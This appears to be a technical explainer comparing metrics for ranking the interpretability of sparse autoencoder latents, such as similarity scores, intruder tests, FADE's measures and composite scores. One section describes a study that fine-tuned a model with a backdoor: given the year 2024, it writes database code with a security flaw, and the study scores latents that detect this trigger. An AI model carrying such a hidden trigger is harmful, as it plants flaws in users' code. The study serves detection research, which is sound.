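Suppose a latent has a rescaled activation of 1 on each of two koala photos and 0.2 on a photo of a car. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the car. The score is (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67, while the unweighted average would be 0.37. With the weights, the researcher doesn't have to choose a number of top images, but a latent can score well even if it has a second meaning that appears only in its weak activations.

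The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a latent that fires on 50 of 50,000 images would score at most about 0.000001, so it can't have produced the scores of up to 1.00 that Pach and colleagues report.

The score can be computed without comparing every pair of images, which would take 1.25 billion similarities for 50,000 images. If each embedding e_n has length 1, the numerator equals ‖Σ a_n e_n‖² − Σ a_n² and the denominator equals (Σ a_n)² − Σ a_n². Each unit then needs only one pass through the images, and the encoder needs to process each image only once.

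In the image model CLIP, the best raw neuron in each of five layers scored 0.01. In one type of sparse autoencoder, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the size of the dictionary. The rescaling in step 2 probably causes some of this gap. If a neuron's activations run from −5 to 5, an activation of zero becomes 0.5 after rescaling, so a pair of images that barely affect the neuron still has a weight of 0.25. Most pairs are like this, and they pull the score towards the average similarity of random images. A sparse latent's lowest activation is zero, so images that don't activate it have no weight.

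The perfect scores also call for some caution. A latent that fires on only two images gets the similarity of that one pair as its score, which is close to 1 if they are near-duplicates, and the largest dictionaries have the most chances to contain such a latent. Requiring a minimum number of activating images helps, as it does with purity. Small differences in score also mean little. When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused, they agreed with the score only 55.7% of the time if the scores differed by less than 0.1.

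The choice of encoder also affects the score. Some encoders place all their embeddings in roughly the same direction, a property called *anisotropy*, so even unrelated images have similar embeddings. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average similarity between images as 0.07 for the encoder DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. A latent that fired at random would therefore score about 0.07 with DINOv3 and 0.52 with CLIP.

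This raises the baseline score for every unit within one encoder, but it makes scores from different encoders incomparable. A simple correction is to subtract the average similarity from the score and divide the result by one minus the average similarity. A score of 0.60 then becomes 0.57 with DINOv3 and 0.17 with CLIP.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder, because it describes each image by the latents that the image activates. They call it the **Tversky Monosemanticity Score**, after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects by counting the features they share and the features that only one of them has. To score a latent:

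1. Count each latent in the dictionary as on for an image if its activation exceeds its own mean activation on the training data. Each image now has a set of latents that are on.
2. Collect the images for which the latent being scored is on, and draw up to 1,000 pairs of them at random.
3. For each pair, compute

similarity = shared / (shared + α × only in the first + β × only in the second),

and average over the pairs.

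Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes the similarity the number of latents that both images turn on divided by the number that either turns on. Suppose one image turns on latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another turns on wings, beaks, feathers and branches. They share three latents out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. If the second image instead turned on wings, engines, runways and sky, the similarity would be 2/6, or 0.33. A latent for bird wings would therefore score higher than one that also fires on aircraft.

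This works only if a concept usually appears in similar surroundings. A latent for the colour red might activate on fire engines, apples and dresses, which share little else, so it would score low even if it activated only on red things. Conversely, a latent could score well because a group of near-duplicate latents always activates with it. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for such cases by measuring how much the embeddings of the activating images vary, although that means using embeddings again.

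The score also depends on how many latents are active in each image, since the two images in a pair always share at least the latent being scored. If each image activates ten latents and a pair shares only that one, the similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 latents per image, it is 1/127, or 0.008. These amounts matter because the average score in one of the tested dictionaries was only 0.084. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores in dictionaries that keep ten active latents per image than in those that keep 32 or 64, and this effect may explain part of the difference.

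Avoiding the encoder saves up to about 30 minutes of computing time per test set in the reported experiments. Sampling pairs takes little compute, and the average score over a whole dictionary stayed the same to three decimal places with as few as 50 pairs per latent. But an average over hundreds of latents hides errors in individual scores, so anyone ranking single latents should check that their order is equally stable.

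The Tversky score and the Monosemanticity Score often agree. With DINOv3, their correlation across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries, but with CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement to CLIP's anisotropy and consider the Tversky score more reliable in that case.

They also removed the latents most relevant to an image class and measured how much accuracy a simple classifier lost on that class. The loss tended to be larger for dictionaries with higher average scores. For CLIP, with four latents removed, the correlation was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for the Monosemanticity Score. For DINOv3, the Monosemanticity Score had a slightly higher correlation than the Tversky score. These results compare whole dictionaries, with 18 data points per model, so they don't show that the best-scoring latent within a dictionary is the best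 one to study. All of these tests used images.

### A clear label with a low similarity score

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) applied the Monosemanticity Score to a model that recommends fashion products on Amazon. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 50 latents on the model's product embeddings and scored each latent by the similarity of the products that activated it. They compared products using the recommender's own embeddings rather than an outside encoder.

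The scores ranged from about 0.075 to 0.201. Latent N3 scored only 0.076, although a language model had labelled it as responding to women's apparel and its top products consistently fitted that label. Alfasi and colleagues explain the low score by saying that these products share a category but lie far apart in the embedding space. That is plausible, because a recommender learns its embeddings from who buys what. A wedding dress and running leggings are both women's apparel, but they may have few buyers in common.

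The label and the score also come from different data, because the language model saw only the products that activated N3 most strongly, while the score includes weaker activations. "Women's apparel" is a broad label, since women's products made up 53% of the model's recommendations. N3 detects this broad category well but is a poor detector of anything narrower. A low similarity score doesn't distinguish a unit like this from one with several unrelated meanings, so it is worth reading some activating examples before discarding a low-scoring unit.

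### The odd-one-out test

A judge can also recognise what a unit's activating texts have in common without putting it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test this with *intruder detection*. For each question, they show a person or a language model four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which one doesn't belong.

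The four activating texts come from the same decile of the latent's activations, sorted by strength. The intruder activates other latents but not the one being tested. Each text is 32 tokens long. Marks surround the tokens on which the latent fires in the activating texts, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so the judge can't identify the intruder from the marks alone. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and guessing gives 20%.

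Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2:

| | Human result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65% |
| Average accuracy in the highest deciles | 78% |
| Latents with accuracy above 80% | One in three |
| Latents with accuracy below 30% | One in seven |

Accuracy was up to 20% higher for texts in the top activation decile than in the bottom one, but it was well above chance even for weak activations. For the clearest latents, it stayed above 75% in the lowest deciles. A researcher who tests only the strongest activations will therefore overrate most latents, but not the best ones.

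In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, and the intruder comes from a different activation decile. If a latent had one meaning and was either on or off, the judge should do no better than chance. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. Perhaps the weak examples were so varied that the strong one looked the least out of place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not both binary and monosemantic.

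A high score on the test doesn't establish that a unit is monosemantic, because units with two meanings can also score well. Suppose a unit fires equally often on academic citations and on Korean text, and a judge recognises both perfectly. The four activating texts are all of one kind with probability 1/8 and split two and two with probability 3/8, and in both cases the intruder is the only text of its kind. They split three and one with probability 1/2, in which case the intruder and one activating text are each the only one of their kind, and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 0.75, higher than the human average of 0.65. The wrong answers can help identify units with two meanings, because the judge will often have chosen the single activating text of the other kind.

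The number of questions limits how finely the test can rank units. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. With 100 questions, it is about 5. But 100 questions of five 32-token texts use 16,000 tokens per latent, excluding instructions. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has 131,072 latents, so testing all of them would take about 2.1 billion tokens. Language models can replace people in this test because their scores follow human scores closely, but with this many tokens, the test is still better suited to a shortlist.

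Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method based on text embeddings, using a model with only 22 million parameters. The method checks whether a new text is closer to a group of activating texts or to a group of non-activating texts. But the AUROC was close to 0.5 in most deciles and reached only 0.64 to 0.70 in the highest, and the scores correlated with the human intruder results at 0.48, compared with 0.84 for a language model. Embeddings summarise the whole text, while a latent may fire on one word in it. The similarity scores that work on images may have the same difficulty with text.

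### Anthropic's rubric

A written description allows a language model to check a unit's activating texts one at a time. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a description of a latent and a text with the activating token highlighted, and asked for a grade:

- **0:** the description has nothing to do with the text.
- **1:** it relates to the text only vaguely, or to a part far from the highlighted token.
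- **2:** it fits the highlighted token loosely, or fits the words around it.
- **3:** it clearly identifies the activating text.

Templeton and colleagues graded about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which they chose because their meanings were straightforward. The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions well, but weaker activations fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transport infrastructure responds weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because strong activations have the most effect on the model's output.

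They show how often each grade occurs at each activation level but don't reduce the grades to one number. A researcher who wants to rank units needs one number for each, and the mean grade is a poor choice. A unit with half its grades at 3 and half at 0 has a mean of 1.5, the same as a unit with half at 1 and half at 2. The first unit has one clear meaning and probably another, while the second never fits its description well. The share of activations graded 3 distinguishes them, since it is 50% for the first unit and zero for the second. This measure is close to purity as defined here.

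Because the rubric grades only texts that activate the latent, it can't detect texts that fit the description but don't activate it. Templeton and colleagues found these misses harder to measure, since generating texts about a concept without bias is difficult and a latent may represent something narrower than its description. Broad descriptions are also a risk, because one like "English text" fits almost every activation of almost any latent in an English dataset. The only safeguard is an instruction to judge relevance relative to ordinary internet text.

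### Detection scoring

In *detection scoring*, a language model writes a description of the unit from texts that activate it. A judge, which may be the same model, then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the unit. The set mixes activating texts with random texts that do not activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. In a related test called *fuzzing*, the judge decides whether the description fits particular highlighted tokens. This test is more useful for units that activate on a single word.

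Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, use plain accuracy. With 4 activating and 10 random windows of text per latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 10 times out of 14 and scores 0.71. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on random texts, which gives the same judge 0.50. Here are the two scores for some possible results on the 14 windows:

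| Judge's answers | Activating windows found | Random windows rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "inactive" | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 2 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Generous | 4 of 4 | 7 of 10 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Perfect | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cautious judge scores higher than the generous one on accuracy but lower on balanced accuracy. An accuracy of 0.79 is only one correct answer better than the judge that found nothing, so it is weak evidence that a latent is well described. Fourteen windows allow only 15 possible scores, so a ranking of thousands of latents will contain large groups of ties. This matters less to Karvonen and colleagues, who average over many latents to compare whole dictionaries.

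Random texts are also easy to reject, and balanced accuracy doesn't correct for this. The description "the word stop" is too broad for EleutherAI's latent, which fires on that word only after "don't" or "won't". But ten random windows are unlikely to contain the word, so the judge will probably make no mistakes. Boggust and colleagues note that tests like this penalise descriptions that are too narrow more than ones that are slightly too broad. Texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the latent would be a stricter test.

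### FADE's four measures

FADE, the framework by Puri and colleagues, uses four measures because a description can fail in several ways. They found that a single judge-based score can be misleading. One older method has a language model predict how strongly a neuron fires on each token. When Puri and colleagues took the 10% of Llama neurons that scored best on that test, the neurons had barely higher clarity and responsiveness than average, and their purity was lower. The four measures are:

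- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts that fit the description, and FADE compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text. The score is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.
- **Responsiveness.** A judge rates ordinary texts as not matching the description (0), partly matching it (1) or clearly matching it (2). FADE discards the partial matches and computes the same formula for the clear matches against the non-matches.
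- **Purity.** This is the average precision of the unit's activations on the same rated texts.
- **Faithfulness.** FADE raises or lowers the unit's activation by several amounts while the model continues 50 texts. If R₀ is the share of continuations that show the concept with the unit switched off, and R is the highest share at any setting, the score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀.

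The printed formula for clarity has the same problem with ties as Ma and colleagues' AUROC. A latent that did not activate on any text would get a perfect score, |0 − 1| = 1, instead of zero.

For responsiveness and purity, the judge rates 500 texts per unit, 50 from the strongest activations and the rest from several lower ranges. Per thousand units, the ratings cost about $3 at the prices Puri and colleagues paid, generating the written texts cost about $1, and computing time cost $25 to $36. At those rates, scoring a dictionary of 34 million latents would cost roughly $1 million. To save money, FADE measures faithfulness only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

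Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each clear match, with the texts sorted from strongest to weakest activation. If the first, second and fourth texts match and the rest don't, the precision values are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. A false alarm near the top lowers purity more than one near the bottom.

The treatment of partial matches can change the purity considerably. Suppose the judge rates six texts, from highest to lowest activation, as clear, partial, partial, clear, none and none. Discarding the partial matches leaves both clear ones at the top, for a purity of 1. Counting the partial matches as false alarms gives (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Discarding them never gives a lower purity than counting them as false alarms, because the discarded texts could only have lowered the precision.

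Discarding partial matches can raise or lower purity compared with counting them as correct. In the example, both methods give 1. But if the order were clear, clear, none, none, partial, partial, discarding the partial matches would still give 1, while counting them as correct would give 0.82.

In a large set of ratings by GPT-4o, 24,766 texts were partial matches and 19,716 were clear ones, so FADE's rule discards more than half of the texts with any connection to the description. Partial ratings are the least reliable, which is a reason to discard them. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the non-matches and 79% of the clear matches, but on only 45% of the partial ones. Still, the rule removes many of the borderline cases that would reveal a loose fit. If a latent described as "the Golden Gate Bridge" fired just as strongly on other famous bridges, and the judge rated those texts as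 partial matches, those texts would not lower the latent's purity.

FADE's purity also depends on how broad the description is. If a unit's activation had nothing to do with the description, its purity would be roughly the share of rated texts that match the description, which is about 7.5% in GPT-4o's ratings after removing partial matches. For a description such as "English text", that share is close to 1 in an English dataset, so any unit would appear almost perfectly pure. Responsiveness would still be low for an unrelated unit, because its activations would be no higher on the matching texts than on the few others. High purity is therefore meaningful only when responsiveness is also high.

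### Telling a bad description from an impure unit

The same latents can get high or low purity scores depending on which model wrote their descriptions. In one of Puri and colleagues' comparisons, average purity was 0.73 with descriptions by GPT-4o, 0.61 with those by Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.35 with those by Llama-3.2-1B, which often failed to follow the required format. A ranking by FADE's purity therefore ranks pairs of units and descriptions.

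Low clarity with high responsiveness and purity usually points to a vague description. One unit fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but was described only as "belt". Its clarity is low because a language model prompted for texts about belts will mostly generate ones about clothing, which don't activate the unit. Its responsiveness and purity are high because the description is still close enough for the judge to identify the real activating texts. Another latent was described as "frequent presence of the token 'self'" in object-oriented code. Its responsiveness was 0.93 and its purity 0.81, but its clarity was low because it fires on only some uses of "self". Discarding either unit for low clarity would be a mistake, since a more precise description might raise the score.

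The combination of high clarity and responsiveness with low purity is more worrying. One Llama neuron was described in published work as firing on names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". Texts with such names do activate it, and the description had scored 0.77 on the older prediction test. But the description's purity was near zero, because the neuron also fires on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in code. A second description, based on "is", had much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. Neither description covers everything the neuron fires on.

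A good unit can show the same pattern if its description is too narrow. If a unit fires on every kind of fruit but is described as "apples", texts about pears will also activate it and count as false alarms. A polysemantic unit can also score high on purity, because Puri and colleagues allow a description to list several unrelated topics, such as "academic citations or Korean text".

A researcher can find out which problem a unit has by reading the strongly activating texts that the judge rated as non-matches. If they are obviously related to the described concept, as pears are to apples, the researcher should widen the description and score the unit again. If the description can only include them by adding "or" and a second topic, the unit is impure.

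## Combining the measures into one ranking

FADE gives each unit four numbers, and a researcher with labelled texts can measure at least purity, specificity and coverage. To sort thousands of units into a single list, the researcher has to combine these numbers into one score. Different ways of combining the same measurements can put different units at the top.

### Three units, ranked three ways

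In the invented corpus of 10,000 texts from earlier, 200 texts show the concept. Unit B fires on 300 texts, 180 of them with the concept. A second invented unit, A, fires on only 20 texts, all with the concept. A third, C, fires on 2,000 texts, including all 200 with the concept.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coverage | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
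| Purity × specificity | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Harmonic mean of coverage and specificity | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

**F1** is the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, 2 × purity × coverage / (purity + coverage). In terms of counts, it equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Purity times specificity ranks A first, although A misses 180 of the 200 texts. F1 ranks B well ahead and gives A and C the same score, although A's errors are all misses and C's are all false alarms. With the harmonic mean of coverage and specificity, C comes close to B even though nine in ten of its activations are false alarms. C's specificity stays fairly high because it activates on only 1,800 of the 9,800 background texts.

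The F1 scores also depend on how common the concept is, because purity does. If half the texts in the corpus showed the concept, B would have an F1 of 0.94 and C 0.92, while A would stay at 0.18. An F1 score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the share of texts that show the concept.

### What a unit can trade away under each rule

The rules differ in how much gain in one measure makes up for a loss in another. Suppose A's coverage rose from 0.10 to 0.11. The last column shows how far its purity could then fall from 1.00 before its score dropped below its original value.

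| Rule for combining purity and coverage | Score of A and C | Score of B | A's purity could fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ranks units as a sum does) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With a sum or a mean, a point of purity counts the same as a point of coverage at every level, so a very high score on one measure can offset a very low score on the other. That is why A and C get a respectable 0.55. With a product, doubling a unit's coverage offsets halving its purity. The harmonic mean gives still more weight to the weaker measure, and the minimum depends only on the weaker measure. A unit with 0.60 on both measures would tie with B under the minimum, although B has much better coverage.

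A sum also requires measures that vary by similar amounts. Specificity usually varies too little, because a sparse unit can't produce many false positives. Any unit that fires on 300 of the 10,000 texts has a specificity of at least 0.969, even if every activation is wrong. Specificity therefore hardly affects the order of such units when it is added to purity or multiplied by it.

A *pass mark* excludes any unit that scores below a chosen level on one measure, whatever its scores on the others. If a researcher requires a coverage of at least 0.5 and ranks the remaining units by purity, B comes first, C second, and A is excluded. If the researcher instead requires a purity of at least 0.9 and ranks by coverage, only A is left. The drawback is that a small shortfall is enough to exclude a unit, so under the first rule a unit with a coverage of 0.49 is dropped however pure it is. But a pass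 mark is easy to justify to someone else because it can be put as a plain requirement, such as "false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary text".

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose latents this way in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a span of text, instead of the usual single-token activations, and searched for latents that respond to types of reasoning such as planning or backtracking. A latent had to reach minimum levels of firing and specificity on two separate portions of the data. They ranked the latents that passed by rival margin, counting general text as one of the rivals. They then set each latent's detection threshold to allow false alarms on at most 5% of 208 background documents, or ten documents.

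### Why narrow detectors win when coverage is missing

Neither purity nor specificity counts misses, so their product doesn't either. Any unit that never fires outside the concept scores 1, whether it fires on all 200 of the concept's texts or only one.

The specificity factor can even rank one unit above another that finds more texts with the concept. A unit that fires on a tenth as many texts as B, 18 with the concept and 12 without, has the same purity of 0.60. It has fewer false alarms, so its specificity is higher and its product is 0.599, against 0.593 for B. The difference is tiny, but it puts the two units in the wrong order for anyone who wants to find the concept.

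In a large dictionary, a useful broad detector is ranked against many narrow latents. Requiring a minimum number of activating texts helps only a little. With a minimum of 15, a latent that fires on 15 of the 200 texts and on nothing else still passes and outranks B. Training can also make a broad latent narrower than it looks. Tian and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, in which a general latent, say for mathematics, does not fire when a more specific one, say for algebra, does. Training encourages absorption because absorption leaves fewer latents active.

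Researchers sometimes want a narrow detector. If a person has to read every text that a unit flags, A provides 20 real examples and no false alarms, while B provides 180 real examples and 120 false alarms. A narrow detector is also a good choice when a few certain cases are enough to start an investigation, or when the concept turns out to be broader than the researcher's question. A's 20 texts, for example, may all show one variety of the concept, and A might detect that variety perfectly.

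Narrow units can also work as a group. Ten units like A that fire on different texts would find all 200 texts with no false alarms, but ten that fire on the same 20 texts would be no better than one. So after choosing the first unit, a researcher building a group should rank the others by how many new hits they add.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that some concepts need a group of latents. When they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, even the best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents could, although it did noticeably worse on new kinds of prompt. For a concept like this, every latent will get a mediocre composite score if the composite includes coverage. If it doesn't, a latent that captures only part of the concept will rank first.

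### How often high-scoring latents miss examples

Tian and colleagues had a language model imitate the texts that activate a latent, which gives some idea of how common such misses are. They call the share of imitations that activate the latent its *feature sensitivity*. About 6% of the latents with high interpretability scores had a sensitivity of one half or less. The language model saw no description of the latent, so a vague description couldn't have caused a miss.

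Sensitivity measured on ten texts per latent is noisy, but noise alone can't explain how many latents scored low. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.85, near the average for dictionaries of this size, about 13 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or below by chance, and almost none would score 0.2 or below. Tian and colleagues found 82 and 23, respectively.

Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the interpretability score and −0.06 with firing frequency, so neither is a good substitute for it. A researcher who wants a composite score to reflect misses has to measure sensitivity separately.

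The problem is also worse in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven different types. Leaving misses out of the score is therefore most harmful in the largest dictionaries, where researchers depend most on automatic ranking.

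The 6% probably understates the risk for a researcher who starts from a concept. Sensitivity measures how often a latent fires on texts like its own activating examples, while coverage measures how often it fires on the researcher's target set. A latent that fires on every request about picking locks could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss nearly all harmful requests. Without labels, it is reasonable to require a minimum sensitivity before ranking latents by interpretability.

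### A threshold that limits the score

Kumar (2026) proposed a composite score that includes purity, specificity and coverage in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Kumar fine-tuned a small language model to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar's goal was to find a latent that fires only on the trigger.

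The **Backdoor Isolation Score** is

BIS = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate),

or F1 times specificity. The invented units A, B and C would score 0.18, 0.71 and 0.15, so the extra factor breaks the tie between A and C in A's favour.

Kumar compared two kinds of dictionary. A crosscoder learns from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, and a Diff-SAE learns from the difference between the two models' activations. At the main layer studied, the best Diff-SAE latent had a BIS of 0.40, with perfect purity and no false alarms, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

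A score of 0.40 with perfect purity implies low coverage. When purity and specificity are both 1, the formula reduces to

BIS = 2 × coverage / (1 + coverage),

and this equals 0.40 when coverage is 0.25. By this measure, the latent misses three quarters of the texts with the trigger.

But no latent could have had higher coverage, because Kumar counts a latent as active only when its activation exceeds the 95th percentile of its own values. A latent can therefore be active on at most 125 of the 2,500 test texts. Since 500 texts contain the trigger, coverage can't exceed 125/500 = 0.25. The highest possible BIS on this data is 0.40, although the paper describes a perfect latent as scoring 1.0.

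Kumar acknowledges that the threshold automatically gives these values to any latent whose strongest activations all fall on trigger texts. The difference between the dictionaries is still real. A latent unrelated to the trigger would have about 25 trigger texts among its top 125, while the best Diff-SAE latent had 125.

The limit undermines two of Kumar's other conclusions. Kumar treats the coverage of 0.25 as a weakness of single latents and suggests combining several, but a latent that fired strongly on all 500 trigger texts would have received the same score. Kumar also concludes that a dictionary of 3,840 latents is as good as one of 30,720, because both scored 0.40 at the main layer. The two dictionaries may differ on the other 375 trigger texts, which the score doesn't count. A threshold at the 80th percentile would allow 500 active texts and make full coverage possible.

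A percentile threshold can cap purity too. If the threshold keeps a share k of all texts and a share π of all texts shows the concept, coverage can't exceed k/π, and when exactly a share k is active, purity can't exceed π/k. In the invented corpus, a 95th-percentile threshold would keep 500 texts, at most 200 of which could show the concept, so purity would be at most 0.40. Both limits are worth computing before interpreting a score.

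The threshold also means that the specificity factor has almost no effect on the score. There can be at most 125 false alarms among the 2,000 texts without the trigger, so specificity is at least 0.94. The crosscoder's best result, at a later layer, had an F1 of 0.246 and a BIS of 0.235.

### A harmonic mean that is mostly purity

Wang and colleagues also use a harmonic mean, which they call **InterpScore**, to compare dictionaries. A language-model judge reads a latent's description and eight texts, four that activate the latent and four that don't, and picks the ones that should activate it. Write r⁺ for the share of activating texts that the judge picks and r⁻ for the share of the others that it leaves out. The score for one latent is

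I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻),

or zero if both shares are zero. InterpScore is 100 times the average of I over 1,000 latents.

Unlike plain or balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean gives zero to a judge that always answers "inactive".

The test sorts the texts by whether the latent fires, so when we use the two shares to assess the unit, r⁺ measures purity rather than coverage. It is the share of activating texts that fit the description. The other share, r⁻, is the share of silent texts that don't fit the description, rather than specificity. It falls only if the four silent texts include one of the latent's misses, which seldom happens for a rare concept if those four are a random sample. Unit A has 180 misses among 9,980 silent texts, so four random ones would include a miss only 7% of the time.

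If r⁺ and r⁻ were computed from the whole invented corpus with an error-free judge, A would score 99, B 75 and C 18. The order is the same as under purity × specificity, even though the formula appears to penalise misses. Choosing silent texts that resemble the description would make the penalty effective.

Wang and colleagues report that one of their dictionaries has more readable explanations than dictionaries trained on single tokens. InterpScore suits that kind of comparison because it averages over 1,000 latents. Eight texts are too few to rank single latents, because they allow only 11 possible scores and each dictionary has 65,536 latents.

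The same paper also reports the share of latents that pass a fixed test. A latent passes if at least six of ten texts that activate it strongly share a concept and no rule about wording or format explains the pattern. In the paper's best dictionary, 34.8% of latents passed, about twice the 17.2% in a standard one. This share is easier to interpret than an average of harmonic means, but it doesn't rank the latents that pass.

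### Adding numbers on different scales

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score whole dictionaries with a sum and don't need a language-model judge. They use 5,000 pairs of short stories, where both stories in a pair are about the same subject but describe it in contrasting ways. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average each latent's activation over the tokens of each story.
2. For each pair, take the absolute difference between the two averages, rescale it, and keep the largest value across latents. This is the contrastive score.
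3. Add the two averages, take the absolute difference from the usual total for that latent across all pairs, rescale it, and keep the largest value again. This is the independence score.
4. Compute contrastive score + independence score − 0.25 × sparsity.

"Sparsity" here presumably means how many latents are active at once, since it counts against the dictionary. The rescaling presumably compares each latent's values across pairs, because setting the largest value within each pair to 1 would give every dictionary the maximum score.

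Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.25 by trying several values and comparing the results with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 dictionaries. Without a penalty, the two methods put 70.1% of pairs of dictionaries in the same order. Agreement rose to 75.5% with a penalty of 1 and to 77.3% with 0.25. Because they chose the penalty to maximise this agreement, the 77.3% is not independent evidence that the score works.

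This formula must be changed to rank single latents, because the largest contrastive value and the largest independence value can come from different latents. A dictionary can therefore score well even if no latent is good at both. Adding the two values for each latent before taking the maximum would avoid this.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, do score individual latents. They asked AI agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the best match to each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and compared each choice with a reference latent chosen by experts. The overall score is the plain mean of three numbers:

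- **Rank.** On each text with the concept, sort all latents by activation and note the chosen latent's place. If its average place is r and the reference latent's is r₀, the score is 100 × 2r₀/(r + r₀). It is 100 when the two are equal and can approach 200.
- **Selectivity.** This is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), or zero if that is negative. The comparison texts include some that are easy to confuse with the concept, such as English texts about Portuguese.
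- **Steering.** A judge rates how strongly the model's output shows the concept, from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over the unmodified model or over steering in a random direction, whichever of the two rated higher, as a percentage of 4 points.

The rank score penalizes misses severely, because a latent that is silent on a text gets the last place, 131,072. Suppose the reference latent comes fifth on all ten texts, and another latent comes fifth on nine and is silent on the tenth. The second latent's average place is about 13,112, and its score is 0.08 out of 100. Using the median place instead of the average would make the score much less sensitive to a single miss.

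The mean gives each part the same weight, but the parts vary by different amounts. Across the ten agents, rank scores span 28 points, selectivity scores 10 and steering scores 11. Differences in rank scores therefore largely determine the overall order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came third on steering with 30.2, close to the best score of 31.5, but seventh overall because its rank score was only 51.7.

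Applying other rules to the published averages changes Sol's position. It would come sixth by the product of the three scores and third by the minimum. Steering is every agent's lowest score, so the minimum would rank agents by steering alone. Tan and colleagues describe the mean as a default summary and also evaluate the three measures separately, which is sensible because someone may care about steering but not about rank.

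### Spread across words

None of these composites distinguishes a unit that responds to one common word from a unit that responds to many expressions of a concept. Both can have high purity, and if the word is common enough in the target set, both can have high coverage. Entropy can separate them by measuring how evenly a unit's responses are spread across words. ReasonScore, which Galichin and colleagues used in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) to look for reasoning latents, includes an entropy term.

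To see what such a term can do, take ten words that often occur in reasoning and let pⱼ be the share of a unit's activation that falls on word j. The entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 10.

A unit that responds equally to all ten words has an entropy H of 1. A unit with 91% of its activation on "wait" and 1% on each of the other nine words has an entropy of 0.22. Multiplying a score by H would therefore move the second unit far down the list.

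High entropy doesn't show that a unit responds to reasoning, because it could respond to all ten words wherever they appear. An entropy term also penalises a good detector of a concept that people nearly always express in the same way.

### Weighting by how often a latent fires

The usual average of interpretability scores over a dictionary counts every latent equally, although some fire thousands of times more often than others. Smith and colleagues suggest weighting each latent's score by its firing frequency, so that the average reflects the latents a researcher would see active on a typical text.

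Their extreme example is a dictionary in which a small group of latents reconstructs the activations and each of the rest detects one specific pair of words. Suppose 9,900 word-pair latents have a score of 0.9 and each fires on 0.01% of tokens, while 100 reconstruction latents have a score of 0.1 and each fires on half of all tokens. The plain average score is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each latent fires is 0.12. The weighted average describes the dictionary better, because about 50 of the 51 latents active on a typical token would be uninterpretable.

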